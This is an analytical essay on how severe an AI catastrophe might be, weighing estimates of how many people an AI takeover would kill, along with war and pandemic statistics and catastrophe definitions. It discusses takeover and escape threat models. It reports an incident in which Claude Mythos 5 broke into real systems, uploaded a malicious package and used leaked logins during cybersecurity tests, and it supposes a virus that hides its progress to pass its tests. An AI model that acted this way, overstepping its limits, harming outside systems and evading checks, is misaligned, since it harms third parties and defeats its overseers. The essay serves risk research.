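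In a reply to Soares's post, Paul Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%. He complained that Soares had not asked how much an AI would gain by killing people. Christiano guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually have. He thought keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

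The fraction is tiny because the AI would lose only a little time at the start of a very long expansion. If galaxies move out of reach at a steady rate over ten billion years, an AI that started one year later would lose one ten-billionth of them.

Greenblatt gives similar figures and distinguishes several ways of sparing people. Protecting the Earth's environment would probably delay the AI by less than a year. Moving everyone into shelters while the AI wrecked the environment would probably take less than a month. The AI might also upload people by scanning their brains and running the scans as software. An industrial expansion that destroyed almost everything people value on Earth could therefore still kill few of them.

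Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would spend far more on protecting the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI's preferences might be just as messy, and he knows of no believable account of AI psychology in which it would be reliably indifferent to humans.

Even if an AI would gain little by killing people, Christiano thinks it might still do so, most likely because of conflict with other AIs. A few days' delay to spare people would barely matter to AIs as a group, but it could make one of them lose a war, so an AI at war might take whatever it could from people. He also worries about weak AIs that kill people in order to win, and about AIs with preferences they couldn't satisfy if humans survived. He thinks AIs could also kill people out of pure indifference, but considers this less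 likely than the other reasons.

Soares replied that the post was only about an AI with no regard for people. He also said he could not rule out with high confidence some small future for humanity, perhaps in an alien zoo. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the book's title suggests, although Soares would count many of these futures as a kind of death.

#### Whether a small cost is small enough

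Even a tiny share of the universe is enormous, so an AI that only slightly preferred to have people around might prefer to keep that share for itself. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out that if an AI could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of them would be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars.

Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of care, in which an AI gives up a small share of what it has, however rich it is. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The commenter accepted that some people behave like this but thought it a poor description of AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. So even if an AI would need few of its resources to keep people alive, we can't say much about whether it would do so until we know which kind of care it would have.

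For people to survive, the AI would also have to care about them in the right way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards until someone wished for the end of humanity. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for tiny worms called nematodes.

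They also doubt that an AI would protect people as conservationists protect wildlife. The supplement's *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* points out that people care about pandas but would be glad to see the end of malarial mosquitoes. Many would also like to alter parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI might preserve humanity just as selectively, perhaps by breeding people who never feel lonely. These examples are good reasons to expect a bad future, but they are weaker support for a high death toll because nobody dies in several of them.

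### How Greenblatt reaches 25% and 50%

Greenblatt does not count it as a takeover if AIs gain power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the deal. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, but he gives a number for almost every step, so readers can see where they disagree with him.

The calculation starts with industrial expansion. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. It might fail for several reasons:

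- The AIs might be so impatient that even a month's delay was a serious loss to them.
- Several AIs might be in an industrial race that none of them could afford to slow down.
- The AIs might never get round to it, just as large organisations rarely attend to tiny priorities unrelated to their main work.

The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about 70%

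Greenblatt then allows for a 30% chance of a much larger motive, which would probably overcome these obstacles. This cuts the 20% to 15% and raises the result to 72%. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He doesn't show how he gets from 25% to 15%, the step that determines how often mass death from expansion becomes extinction.

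The other causes add less. Greenblatt gives a 4% chance of extinction from an active wish to kill. For deaths in the struggle for power, he gives a 5% chance of extinction in takeovers where expansion has not already killed everyone. Added together, these come close to his total of about 25%:

0.15 + 0.04 + (0.85 × 0.05) = 0.23

In the 75% of takeovers that leave survivors, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. Much of this comes from the struggle for power, which he thinks could kill most people or almost nobody. The expected share of humanity that dies is then:

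0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) = 0.51, or about 50%

Greenblatt has changed these numbers several times. In a comment on Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to 20%. In the discussion of his own notes, he raised the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and the chance that it would lead to something like extinction to perhaps 25%. If his figures for the other causes stayed the same, the total chance of extinction would be about a third.

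His definitions also differ from those in the forecasting questions. He counts an extinction within 300 years of the takeover, while Metaculus allows 25 years for near-extinction. He also counts people as dead if an AI has turned them into very different people without their informed consent, though a census would count them as alive. But he counts people who agreed to be uploaded as survivors, which a census probably would not.

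### How likely even slight care is

Greenblatt's 85% rests partly on trade with distant civilisations. An AI might keep people alive because it expects to meet aliens who would reward it for doing so. Even without any contact, it might spare people because it reasons that powerful civilisations elsewhere would advance the goals of AIs that do. Decision theorists call this acausal trade.

When a reader asked how much of his optimism came from each source, Greenblatt tentatively attributed 60% to trade and 40% to the AI's own values. In another comment, he estimated the two chances separately. He gave a 35% chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons, and a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome.

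Another bidder might well offer more. One commenter suggested that aliens might prefer to keep humans frozen, or in a pleasant zoo designed for the aliens' own purposes. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something as bad for people as death. But nobody knows whether such bidders exist, and an AI would have to decide what to do with people before it could find out much about any bidders.

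The estimate changes a lot without trade. Suppose an AI could have a small motive to spare people only because of its own values, which has a 35% chance, and that such a motive is enough 85% of the time. Expansion would then spare people in only about 30% of takeovers. It would kill a large share of humanity in the other 70%, except in any cases where the AI did not want to expand quickly.

One reader of Redwood Research's edition of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accepts the general argument but puts the chance that the AI would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader assigns about 1% to care that comes from training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of history who solved alignment, and 5% to 10% to trade with aliens. If the reader's total replaces Greenblatt's 85%, the AI's expansion would kill a large share of humanity in roughly nine takeovers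 out of ten.

The reader's 1% estimate for training rests on a selection effect. Alignment work would have to go very well for an AI to care about people in the right way, and an AI aligned that well probably would not have taken over. An AI that has seized power is therefore less likely than other AIs to care about people. But an AI could refuse to obey people and still have some regard for them, so the selection effect alone can't justify a figure as low as 1%.

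Greenblatt replies to similar doubts by pointing to humans, who give some weight to what other creatures want even though only a narrow range of possible minds would do so. Humans are only one example, as a critic objected, and AI training differs from evolution in ways that could make care either more or less likely. Greenblatt has given two estimates of the chance that an AI would itself care, 35% and roughly 50%. The evidence doesn't seem good enough to rule out either figure or a much lower one.

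### From takeovers to catastrophes

Greenblatt's 25% is the chance of extinction given a takeover, not given a catastrophe, and takeovers that killed hardly anyone would not count as catastrophes. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that at least 10% of people die in 60% of takeovers. Since every extinction is among those cases, the chance of extinction given mass death is:

0.25 / 0.60 = 0.42, or 42%

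Greenblatt did not give the 60% figure, but his totals limit what it could be. If a takeover kills half of humanity on average, at least 44% of takeovers must kill at least 10% of people. If only 44% did, the average would be about 50% even if those takeovers killed everyone and each of the rest killed just under 10%. The chance of extinction given mass death must therefore be between 25% and 56%, leaving aside the different time limits.

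That range applies only to catastrophes caused by takeovers. The chance of near-extinction would be at least as high, because some takeovers might leave a few hundred million people alive. Someone who agrees with Greenblatt that most takeovers would leave survivors could therefore still put AI's severity above the latest Metaculus median of 30%.

### Conquest and the fate of other species

Greenblatt's estimate of deaths in the struggle for power is fairly low, partly because human coups often kill few people. An AI might also gain by keeping some human allies for a while, and mass killing could provoke a stronger response. In *AI 2027*, a fictional account of how AI might develop, AIs kill most people only at the end. Greenblatt notes that the killing made almost no difference to their success, because they had already built up their power gradually. Even an AI that needed to kill might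 gain little by killing 90% of people if killing 30% would be enough.

Critics in the same discussion replied that people who stage coups want a population to rule and AIs would not. Greenblatt answered that some rulers live off minerals and need very few citizens, but another commenter pointed out that these rulers still need to sell the minerals, and mass murder could bring sanctions. An AI with its own robots would not need such customers, though it would be more like a human conqueror while it still needed human workers.

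Rivalry among AIs might not help people much either. A commenter on Soares's post observed that the colonial powers fought each other constantly and still conquered other peoples, and expected competing AIs to cooperate in much the same way to take power from humans. This is a reason to expect a takeover, but it is a poor guide to how many people would die, because colonial history includes both mass death and long periods of rule over people who survived.

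Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for better evidence in reference classes, which are groups of similar past events. One class is the arrival of a species much more intelligent than those around it. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest animals, went extinct shortly after humans arrived. About 16% of mammal species of all sizes are projected to go extinct over the next 100 years, based on how threatened each one is now.

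Freitas-Groff's weighted average for this class is much lower, at 6.7% over 50 years, partly because some of the estimates divide the human figures by eight, the number of great ape species, or by about 450, the number of primate species. They do this because no other ape or primate seems to have driven another species extinct. The division makes sense for estimating what a new intelligence might do in general. But humans are the only primates that took over the world, so the undivided figures are the right ones for estimating what happens after a takeover.

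Extinction rates also leave out many deaths. A species can lose 95% of its members and still survive, so a 16% extinction rate could accompany a much higher rate of near-extinction. By contrast, people keep enormous numbers of cows and chickens alive, but only because these animals are useful.

People hunted many animals for food, and an AI would have no need to eat people. Freitas-Groff thinks this difference may not matter, because in both cases a newcomer uses its surroundings without regard for its neighbours. But people train AI systems, which gives them an influence that mammoths never had over humans, and they might give an AI some concern for humans even if the training fails in other ways. Humans also caused most of these losses when they were poor, and an AI in control of the Earth could spare far more for others. It could also be much further ahead of us than we were of the mammoths,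 and do in years what took humans thousands of years.

Freitas-Groff's averages across all the reference classes, including earlier inventions and powerful organisations, suggest that advanced AI would control 16% to 26% of humanity's resources and that the chance of human extinction by 2070 is between 0.03% and 4%. The gap between these figures fits the human record, in which people have taken land from far more species than they have wiped out. But dividing one figure by the other would not give the chance of extinction after a takeover, because a share of resources is not the probability of a takeover.

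## Whether the death toll would be all or nothing

Greenblatt expects some AI takeovers to kill a large share of humanity and leave the rest alive. If such middling tolls are rare, conditional severity is high even if extinction is very unlikely. Suppose that, of 1,000 conflicts with AI, 970 kill under 1% of people, 5 kill about half and 25 kill everyone. The chance of extinction is only 2.5%, but 25 of the 30 conflicts that kill at least a tenth of humanity kill everyone, a conditional severity of 83%. Someone who learned that an AI had killed 10% of people would then have good reason to expect it to kill the rest.

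The latest Metaculus median of 30% implies something quite different, with more than two milder catastrophes for every near-extinction.

### Levin's estimate

John Clark Levin, who writes about AI, argued in a reply to Greenblatt that middling tolls would be rare. Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence will cause extinction or leave only a tiny fraction of people alive in zoo-like conditions. He gives an 8% chance that it will kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it will kill fewer than 1%. The share of the first outcome among those that kill more than 1% is:

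0.29 / (0.29 + 0.08) = 0.78, or 78%

By Levin's numbers, conditional severity is at least that high. This is because some of the outcomes in the 8% would kill less than a tenth of humanity and drop out of the calculation, and others would kill more than 95% and count as near-extinctions.

Levin also says a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. His numbers give that figure if every takeover kills more than 1% of people and those with middling death tolls kill half on average, so the 89% seems to leave out takeovers that kill hardly anyone. Including them would lower the average but not the severity, because they would not count as catastrophes.

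Levin's three categories don't prove that the possible tolls form two peaks. A commenter on *Various AI doom pathways and how likely they are*, a LessWrong post with a reader poll, made a similar point about answers that clustered at both ends of the scale. The end categories on a scale of odds are open-ended, so one broad distribution can have most of its weight in them. But the severity depends only on the weight of each category, so the 78% would be the same with one peak or two.

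### Resistance and collapse

Levin's first argument is that people would fight back. If an AI's industrial expansion were about to boil the oceans, people would resist desperately. Either they would beat the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin thinks that for billions to die while billions lived, the AI would need an oddly precise level of concern for people. It would have to care too little to avoid killing billions as a side effect, but enough to disarm the survivors instead of killing them, even though disarming them would probably take more effort.

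However, an AI could end organised resistance long before killing everyone. Stephen Clare and Rani Martin note in *How bad could a war get* that more than half of Paraguay's people may have died in the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, although the estimates are very uncertain. Paraguay lost, and the rest of its people survived. A fairly weak AI might likewise kill a great many people to win, then stop once the survivors could no longer threaten it.

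Greenblatt's estimates include the kind of outcome Levin finds implausible. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that in about 10% of takeovers, industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity without causing extinction. These cases add about seven percentage points to the average toll, so roughly 70% of people must die in them, leaving nearly 2.5 billion alive. Levin objects that so many survivors would be a nuisance to the AI. They might not be if the AI was far enough ahead of humans to ignore or shelter them.

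A war could also end in a settlement. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that conflicts between states are far more likely than civil wars to end in a negotiated peace. One explanation it cites is that governments and rebels find it harder than two states do to make promises the other side can trust. People and an AI would probably have the same problem, especially if the AI was growing stronger and could soon get better terms by breaking the deal. Even a temporary truce could keep the death toll at a middling level for a while, but Metaculus would still count a near-extinction if the AI went on to kill nearly everyone within 25 years.

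Levin also argues that defences tend to hold until they fail all at once. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories keep deaths down, but if they stop working, the death rate can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from an enemy that wants to kill them, but massacres can follow once the army is defeated. Levin expects a hostile superintelligence either to lose early or to overwhelm the armies, hospitals, power grids and supply chains that keep people alive.

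A disaster could lead to further failures by reducing cooperation as well as by breaking supply chains. The economist Robin Hanson argues that people cooperate less in a severe crisis, when they no longer expect to need each other's trust later (Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*). In an illustrative model of an extreme disaster, only one in 50 survivors of the initial disruption also survives the collapse.

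Still, a sudden jump in deaths could stop well short of everyone. If a disease kills 2% of infected people when hospitals are working and 20% when they are not, most infected people survive either way. Humanity also has many armies and health systems, and they might not all fail together. Even if they did, near-extinction would follow only if something kept killing people afterwards. A hostile AI might do that, so Levin's second argument depends heavily on the AI's goals and on which people it can reach.

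### The airliner comparison

Levin's third argument is that only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would lead a superintelligence to kill about half of humanity. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill 35% or 50%. A plane can crash at many speeds and angles, but few combinations produce forces that kill about half the passengers.

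US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records support Levin's description. Its *Survivability of Accidents Involving Part 121 U.S. Air Carrier Operations* (2001) covers 568 accidents between 1983 and 2000. More than 80% of the people on board survived in 528 of them, and fewer than 20% did in 34. In the other six, the share was in between. These figures include cargo flights, which carry few people. People on board died in 12.5% of the accidents, a share that fell to 4.1% in 2001–2017, according to AeroSafety World's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020).

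The NTSB's *Accidents Involving Passenger Fatalities* lists the passenger deaths in each of 49 fatal accidents between 1982 and 2009. Of these, 23 killed every passenger and five killed between 20% and 80%. Metaculus uses thresholds of 10% and 95% for humanity. Of the 49 accidents, 36 killed at least 10% of the passengers, and 26 of those killed at least 95%, which gives a "severity" of 72%, or 69% without the four planes hijacked on 11 September 2001.

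Airliner death tolls are so lopsided largely because everyone on board goes through the same impact. The NTSB examined 26 serious accidents involving fire and judged that seven were unsurvivable because of the impact forces. In the other 19, survival depended more on where people sat and whether they got out before the fire reached them. At least a fifth of the people on board died in seven of those 19, and five of the seven had middling tolls, including Sioux City in 1989, where 110 of 285 passengers died.

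A disaster that kills most people would not necessarily kill everyone. According to Hanson, the chance of extinction depends on how much people differ in their ability to withstand a disaster. If they differ little, a disaster slightly stronger than one that kills most people will kill everyone. If they differ a lot, because of where they live, what they have stored or how healthy they are, killing each further group of survivors takes a much stronger disaster. In Hanson's example, the yearly chance of extinction is about 1 in 1,000 if people hardly differ and 1 in 500,000 if they differ a lot.

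An AI that made the whole planet too hot to live on would expose everyone to the same danger. Some people would at first be much harder to kill than others with pathogens or robots, though the AI might adapt its methods to reach them.

Levin also expects AI to pass quickly through the range in which it could kill only some of humanity. For thousands of years nobody could destroy a city centre in an instant, but within a few decades of Hiroshima, people had enough nuclear weapons to do it tens of thousands of times. Yet nobody has used one in war since 1945. An AI could likewise have far more destructive power than it needs without using all of it, so Levin's argument also depends on middling intentions being rare. An AI that intends to kill only as many people as it must to win has a middling intention, however powerful it is.

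### What wars and pandemics suggest

The death tolls of wars and pandemics are spread over an enormous range, with fewer and fewer cases towards the top and no sign of a second peak near 100%. Clauset and colleagues report that the median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. The pattern is similar for the 72 epidemics since 429 BC that Cirillo and Taleb (2020) examined in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million, because a few very large epidemics caused most of the deaths.

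Researchers often describe the largest events with a power law, in which the chance that a toll is at least *x* is:

P(toll ≥ *x*) = *k* × *x*^(−*a*)

Here *k* is a constant, and a smaller *a* means that very large events are more common. Multiplying the toll by a given factor always reduces the chance by the same proportion. Since 95% is 9.5 times 10%, the chance that an event which kills at least 10% of people kills at least 95% is:

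P(toll ≥ 95% | toll ≥ 10%) = 9.5^(−*a*)

This simple version leaves out how hard the last survivors might be to kill. For a population whose members differ a lot in their ability to survive, Hanson uses the formula 1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*, where *D* is the actual toll, *S* is the toll that the power law would give and *T* is the total population. Under this formula, an event that kills 95% of people must be 171 times as strong as one that kills 10%. Cirillo and Taleb use a different formula to keep the toll below the world's population, and under theirs the event must be about 28 times as strong. The last column of the table applies these formulas to the published values of *a*.

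| Events and assumption | Value of *a* | Chance that a toll of at least 10% reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Wars between states, simple power law (Clauset and colleagues) | 0.53 | 30% |
| Wars, range of published estimates (Clare and Martin) | 0.35 to 0.74 | 19% to 45% |
| Wars, people differ little (Hanson) | 0.41 | 40% |
| Wars, people differ a lot (Hanson) | 0.41 | 12% |
| Pandemics, simple power law (Cirillo and Taleb) | 0.62 | 25% |
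| Pandemics, limited by world population (Cirillo and Taleb) | 0.62 | 13% |

These chances are all above the Metaculus medians of 5% for nuclear war and 8% for biological catastrophes, and some match or exceed the latest AI median of 30%. A severity of 30% therefore doesn't require an all-or-nothing toll. Forecasters who give nuclear war 5% must expect very large wars to be rarer than a power law predicts, perhaps because of the physical reasons to expect survivors.

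That expectation is well grounded, because the calculation goes far beyond the data. A tenth of humanity today is about 50 times the number of combatants who died in the Second World War. Vasco Grilo's *Can a war cause human extinction* puts combatant deaths at about 0.5% of the world's population in the First World War and 0.8% in the Second, and the world's population grew during both.

Other curves may also fit the data on wars and epidemics about as well as a power law. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) found that a power law fits the 51 largest wars between states well. But Clare and Martin found only two studies that had compared a power law with other curves, and in both, some of the others fitted the data about as well. They also report an argument by Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky that enormous wars are rarer than a power law predicts, because as a war grows,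 public pressure for peace increases and the fighting becomes too complex to manage. For epidemics, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the data and found that curves that predict far fewer extreme events could explain them equally well.

The estimates are uncertain even if the power law is right. Moving Cirillo and Taleb's tail estimate by one standard error in either direction changes the 13% to about 5% or 21%. Cirillo and Taleb had earlier applied their method to 2,000 years of conflict in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), and concluded that the average recorded toll seriously understates the risk from the largest wars. The lack of past near-extinctions is therefore only limited reassurance.

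Clare and Grilo disagree about how far to trust the curve. Clare originally extended a power law to 8 billion deaths and estimated a chance of just under 1% that a war would cause extinction this century. Grilo objected that a power law makes the step from 800 million deaths to 8 billion exactly as likely as the step from 8 billion to 80 billion, even though 80 billion deaths are impossible. He fitted 111 kinds of curve and took the median result, a yearly chance of extinction of about 1 in 16 trillion. His own power-law fit gave a chance nearly two billion times as high. Clare accepted that the original estimate was too high but found Grilo's figure implausibly low for a world with more than 12,000 nuclear warheads.

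Data on how wars escalate partly support Levin. Clauset and colleagues found that a war's yearly death toll is about as likely to rise tenfold as to fall tenfold. Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, but wars between states can still escalate further. Such escalation could push a war's death toll far beyond 10% of humanity, but it would not make 100% more likely than 50%. A war with AI would have to differ from past wars for that to be true, for example because the AI would not need living people to rule, tax or trade with.

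### Whether a misbehaving AI plans carefully

Levin's fourth argument is that AI is prone to irrationality. People who expect some humans to survive often assume that the AI would calculate how few resources it would need to keep them alive. But Levin says that when AI systems defy people today, it is usually because they have slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. A future system might run a physics experiment, get a result that overturned its understanding of the world and decide to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself.

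In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents that give some evidence of how AI systems misbehave. Its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details that one of those systems leaked to get into a security company's database.

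The model had kept calling its surroundings a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it a sign of real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm.

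The model also seemed to continue because it had already started. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with a reminder to stay within the task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A careful planner would not forget a rule so quickly, so Levin has some reason to doubt that a dangerous AI would weigh every cost.

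But Anthropic found no sign of the malice Levin describes. The models were trying to solve their assigned exercises, and they did not hide what they did or coordinate with other AI systems. Whenever a message left no doubt that the target was on the real internet, Mythos 5 gave up its original way of uploading the package. This looks more like a narrow focus on the task than a wish to hurt anyone.

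Recklessness doesn't point clearly towards an all-or-nothing toll either. A reckless AI might kill people it could easily have spared, or attack before it was strong enough to win and lose after killing many. It might also forget that it needed people to run its power supply. Irrationality weakens the argument that an AI would spare people because doing so would take few resources, but it could lead to intermediate death tolls as well as extinction.

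The incidents are a small and unusual sample. All four happened at one company, in one outside partner's tests, where the models' task was to hack something and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were absent. Anthropic relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not show everything that influenced them, and arranged for METR to investigate independently. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Behaviour that changes this much between successive models is a poor guide to how a superintelligence would behave.

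## Which events count as AI catastrophes

An AI catastrophe could result from a terrorist using a chatbot to design a virus, an army's software starting a nuclear war by mistake, or a superintelligence seizing the world. These events would probably kill very different shares of humanity, so any single figure for the severity of an AI catastrophe is an average that depends on which events a forecaster includes and how likely each one is.

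In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger sorted scenarios by how powerful the AI is and by what causes the disaster, such as a programmer's mistake, a terrorist's plan, an arms race or the AI's own goals. They found several dozen ways AI could end civilisation or cause extinction. Five broad kinds of event cover most of the cases that could kill a tenth of humanity.

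### Five kinds of event

AI systems that took over would stay in control and could keep killing for as long as they had a reason to. No older hazard is much like this. If a takeover kills at least a tenth of humanity, Greenblatt's estimates imply a 25% to 56% chance that it causes extinction, and Levin's imply at least a 78% chance that it leaves almost nobody alive.

A failed takeover ends when people regain control or the AI breaks down. An AI might release a pathogen to weaken the governments opposing it and still lose. In one of Turchin and Denkenberger's examples, an AI causes a disaster just to escape from its developers. The death toll would probably be closer to that of a world war than to extinction, because the killing would usually stop with billions of people still alive. But an AI could do most of its damage before it lost, so a failed takeover may be more severe than an ordinary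 war.

When people use AI to make a weapon, the severity of the catastrophe depends mostly on the weapon. AI might make a pathogen deadlier or allow more people to make one, but once released, the pathogen would spread like any other engineered disease and could not search for survivors. Swarms of armed drones are a partial exception because they could search for people, at least while someone kept them supplied.

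AI could also trigger a nuclear war. According to Hadshar, one XPT team worried that overconfident militaries would adopt AI for strategic planning without understanding it. Another imagined a military computer virus that learns to hide its own progress, passes its tests and then launches a real attack to prove itself. A nuclear war would produce the same soot and famine however it started, so one triggered by AI should be about as severe as any other. A war that an AI started as the first step in a takeover would be much more dangerous, and it makes more sense to count it as a takeover.

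The last kind of event is a failure of infrastructure that AI runs. One XPT team listed energy, the internet, food supply and finance as systems where this could happen. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if essential institutions share the same models, they may fail at the same time. The result would resemble the collapse that might follow a war or a pandemic, but without the destroyed cities or the disease. Farms and power stations would still be standing, and people would try to run them by hand, so it would be hard for such a failure to kill a tenth of humanity and much harder for it to kill 95%.

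Turchin and Denkenberger think even a computer virus far less intelligent than a human might cause extinction if it had some AI abilities and took over billions of sophisticated, largely autonomous robots. That would require many more robots than exist today.

### How the average works

If the kinds of event don't overlap, the severity of AI catastrophes as a whole is the sum of each kind's share multiplied by its severity:

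severity = (share₁ × severity₁) + (share₂ × severity₂) + …

Each share is the fraction of all AI catastrophes that are of one kind, so the shares add up to 100%. The numbers in the table are purely illustrative. The table leaves out infrastructure failures to keep the example short. A "deadly takeover" is a successful takeover that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

| Kind of AI catastrophe | Share of AI catastrophes | Severity | Share × severity |
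|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | 40% | 5% | 2.0% |
| AI-triggered nuclear war | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Failed takeover | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Deadly takeover | 30% | 75% | 22.5% |
| All | 100% | | 25.9% |

The average severity is 26%, although no kind of event has a severity near that figure. Deadly takeovers make up less than a third of the catastrophes but 87% of the near-extinctions. If infrastructure failures with a severity of 3% made up a fifth of AI catastrophes, and the other kinds kept the same proportions relative to each other, the average would drop to 21%.

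Now suppose another forecaster has exactly the same beliefs but counts the pandemics as pandemics and the wars as nuclear wars. Only the takeovers remain, and they were 40% of the original total. The severity of AI becomes:

(1.0% + 22.5%) / 40% = 59%

The narrow count more than doubles the figure, but the actual danger is the same, and the estimated overall chance of near-extinction from AI hardly changes. If AI caused a quarter of all global catastrophes under the broad count, the same share as in the latest Metaculus forecast, it would cause a tenth under the narrow one. Out of 100 global catastrophes of any kind, AI would then cause 6.5 near-extinctions under the broad count and 5.9 under the narrow one. The definition therefore matters less for comparing the total danger from each hazard than for comparing severities.

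In this example, AI's severity remains well above that of the other hazards under both counts, because takeovers are so much deadlier than anything else. Under the broad count, AI's severity would fall to 10% only if deadly takeovers made up about 7% of AI catastrophes, with the other kinds in the same proportions to one another as before.

The formula also suggests a possible reason for the fall in the Metaculus median for AI. With the severities in the table, the earlier median of 68% would imply that deadly takeovers made up 90% of AI catastrophes, and the latest median of 30% would imply 36%. The median could have fallen this far simply because forecasters came to expect more AI-assisted pandemics and wars, or started counting them as AI catastrophes.

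Individual forecasters also disagree far more than the medians show. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post that compares forecasts from several websites, reports that when the median was 50%, a quarter of forecasters gave 15% or less and a quarter gave 87.5% or more. Some of that disagreement must be about AI itself, but two people who agreed about AI could still differ almost as much if one was thinking of bioterrorism and the other of a takeover.

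### How the questions assign the cause

The Metaculus question about AI's share of catastrophes uses the term AI "failure-mode" in its title and defines it as a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". Someone who read only the title might leave out a catastrophe in which an AI helped a terrorist exactly as asked, because the AI would not have failed in the ordinary sense.

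The XPT used a different rule for extinction, under which AI had to be the direct or proximate cause of the deaths (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). That included events that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the previous year. The Metaculus question about a population below 5,000 has the same wording.

A group might use AI to design a pathogen, then make and release it, killing 15% of humanity. This would count under the XPT rule if the group could not have succeeded without AI and AI helped until shortly before the release. It might not count on Metaculus, because the principal cause was arguably the people who decided to release the pathogen. It might not count under the XPT rule either if AI helped only with the design and the group then spent 18 months on production.

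"But for" is usually easier to satisfy than "principally", so the XPT rule should count more pandemics and wars as AI catastrophes and produce a lower severity. This may be one reason, besides the stricter threshold, why the XPT figures were lower than those on Metaculus at the time. In their written arguments, the XPT teams treated nuclear war and engineered pathogens as ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, so at least some participants were using a broad count.

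Questions about smaller disasters differ even more in what they count, so their probabilities can't be compared without checking their definitions. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes two Metaculus questions that require an AI to behave unexpectedly and exclude disasters that people ordered or caused by negligence. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, one question excludes cases where AI helps a person develop a weapon but takes no part in the decisions. Another counts misuse, and its traders gave a 32% chance of a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030.

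A takeover by misaligned AI could also be counted under another hazard. A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) considered how advanced AI might affect the chance of a war with at least a million deaths, and noted that such a takeover might be hard to classify. If historians called it a war, the measured severity of war would rise and that of AI catastrophes would fall.

No rule can remove the ambiguity entirely, because big accidents usually have several causes. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of a self-driving Uber car that hit a pedestrian. The software did not recognise the person, the safety driver was not watching the road, and managers and regulators had allowed the test. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest looking for the main contributor, since preventing it would help most. This is sensible advice for engineers, but people might be unable to agree on the main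 contributor to an AI-assisted pandemic.

### What a 10% threshold leaves out

The deaths linked to AI so far are far below the threshold for a global catastrophe. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases for fatal and near-fatal incidents. The largest group was accidents involving fully or partly self-driving vehicles, well over 30 of them fatal. Most involved Teslas, and in many cases it is unclear whether Autopilot was on.

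About 15 incidents involved robotic weapons or other military uses of AI. In almost all of them a person decided to attack, and some of the weapons contained no AI at all. One possible exception was a drone attack in Libya, allegedly the first time a fully autonomous weapon had targeted people. Tuovinen also found deaths after failures of systems meant to protect people, such as a gunfire detector that led to a police raid in which a teenager died. In two other cases, people suspected that chatbot conversations had played a part in a suicide.

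The search was not exhaustive, and newspapers surely miss many cases. But even if AI had killed 800 people in such incidents, that would be a millionth of the toll needed for a global catastrophe today. The threshold excludes nearly all the accidents that weak systems cause and leaves a very unusual selection of events, so we can't conclude from these incidents that an AI catastrophe would be mild.

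Suppose, again with invented numbers, that weak AI systems cause 1,000 fatal failures, one of which kills a tenth of humanity, and that extremely capable systems cause ten, five of which kill that many. The capable systems then cause about 1% of the failures but five of the six catastrophes. If an AI killed 800 million people, that would be strong evidence that it was extremely capable, and so more likely than a weak system to be able to kill everyone else.

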